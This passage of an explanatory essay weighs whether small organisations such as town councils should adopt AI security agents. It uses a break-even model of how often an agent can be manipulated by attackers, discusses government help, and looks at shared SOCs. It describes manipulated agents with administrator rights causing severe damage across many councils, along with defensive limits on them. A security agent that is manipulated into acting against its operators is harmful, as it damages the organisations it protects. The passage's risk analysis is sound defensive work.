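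Going without AI isn't safe for the council either, if cheaper attacks make it worth attacking for the first time. In the break-even model, weak organisations have more to gain from an agent. Suppose the council catches 10 percent of intrusions alone and would catch 60 percent with an agent, but a manipulated agent could do severe damage because nobody is there to stop it (k = 3). The agent is still worthwhile if attackers successfully manipulate it in fewer than about 14 percent of intrusions. For the well-staffed team in the earlier example, the threshold at the same k was 5 percent. Weak organisations can therefore tolerate more frequent manipulation, but they are also the least able to follow the advice on using an agent safely.

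Few small firms seem to have reached this decision yet. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* reports a survey in which 43 percent of small and medium-sized Australian businesses used AI, mostly to write content and analyse data, but agents were still largely unused.

The US order calls for helping rural hospitals and community banks get advanced tools. Access alone won't help much, because a hospital that can't keep up with patches probably can't supervise an agent that finds more flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate wants customers to buy only from suppliers that build security in from the start. A town council can't make a large software company do that, but a national government can, by making safe default settings a condition of its own contracts. Small customers would then get the same settings without asking.

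Some protection doesn't require small organisations to run anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes plans to scan British networks for exposed flaws and block known malicious sites across the country. Governments could also pay for shared SOCs, in which trained staff supervise agents for hundreds of councils or clinics. If 200 councils that could not afford an analyst alone each contributed $20,000 a year, their combined $4 million would pay for about 20 analysts at $200,000 each.

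A shared SOC also concentrates the risk. One successful manipulation, or one withdrawn model, could affect all 200 councils on the same day, and an agent with administrator rights over every council would be an obvious target for a hostile state. The operator could reduce this risk by giving the agent separate credentials for each council, limiting how many machines it can isolate in an hour without approval, and keeping a second model from a different supplier ready. Most councils could not afford these precautions alone, but a SOC serving 200 councils reasonably could.
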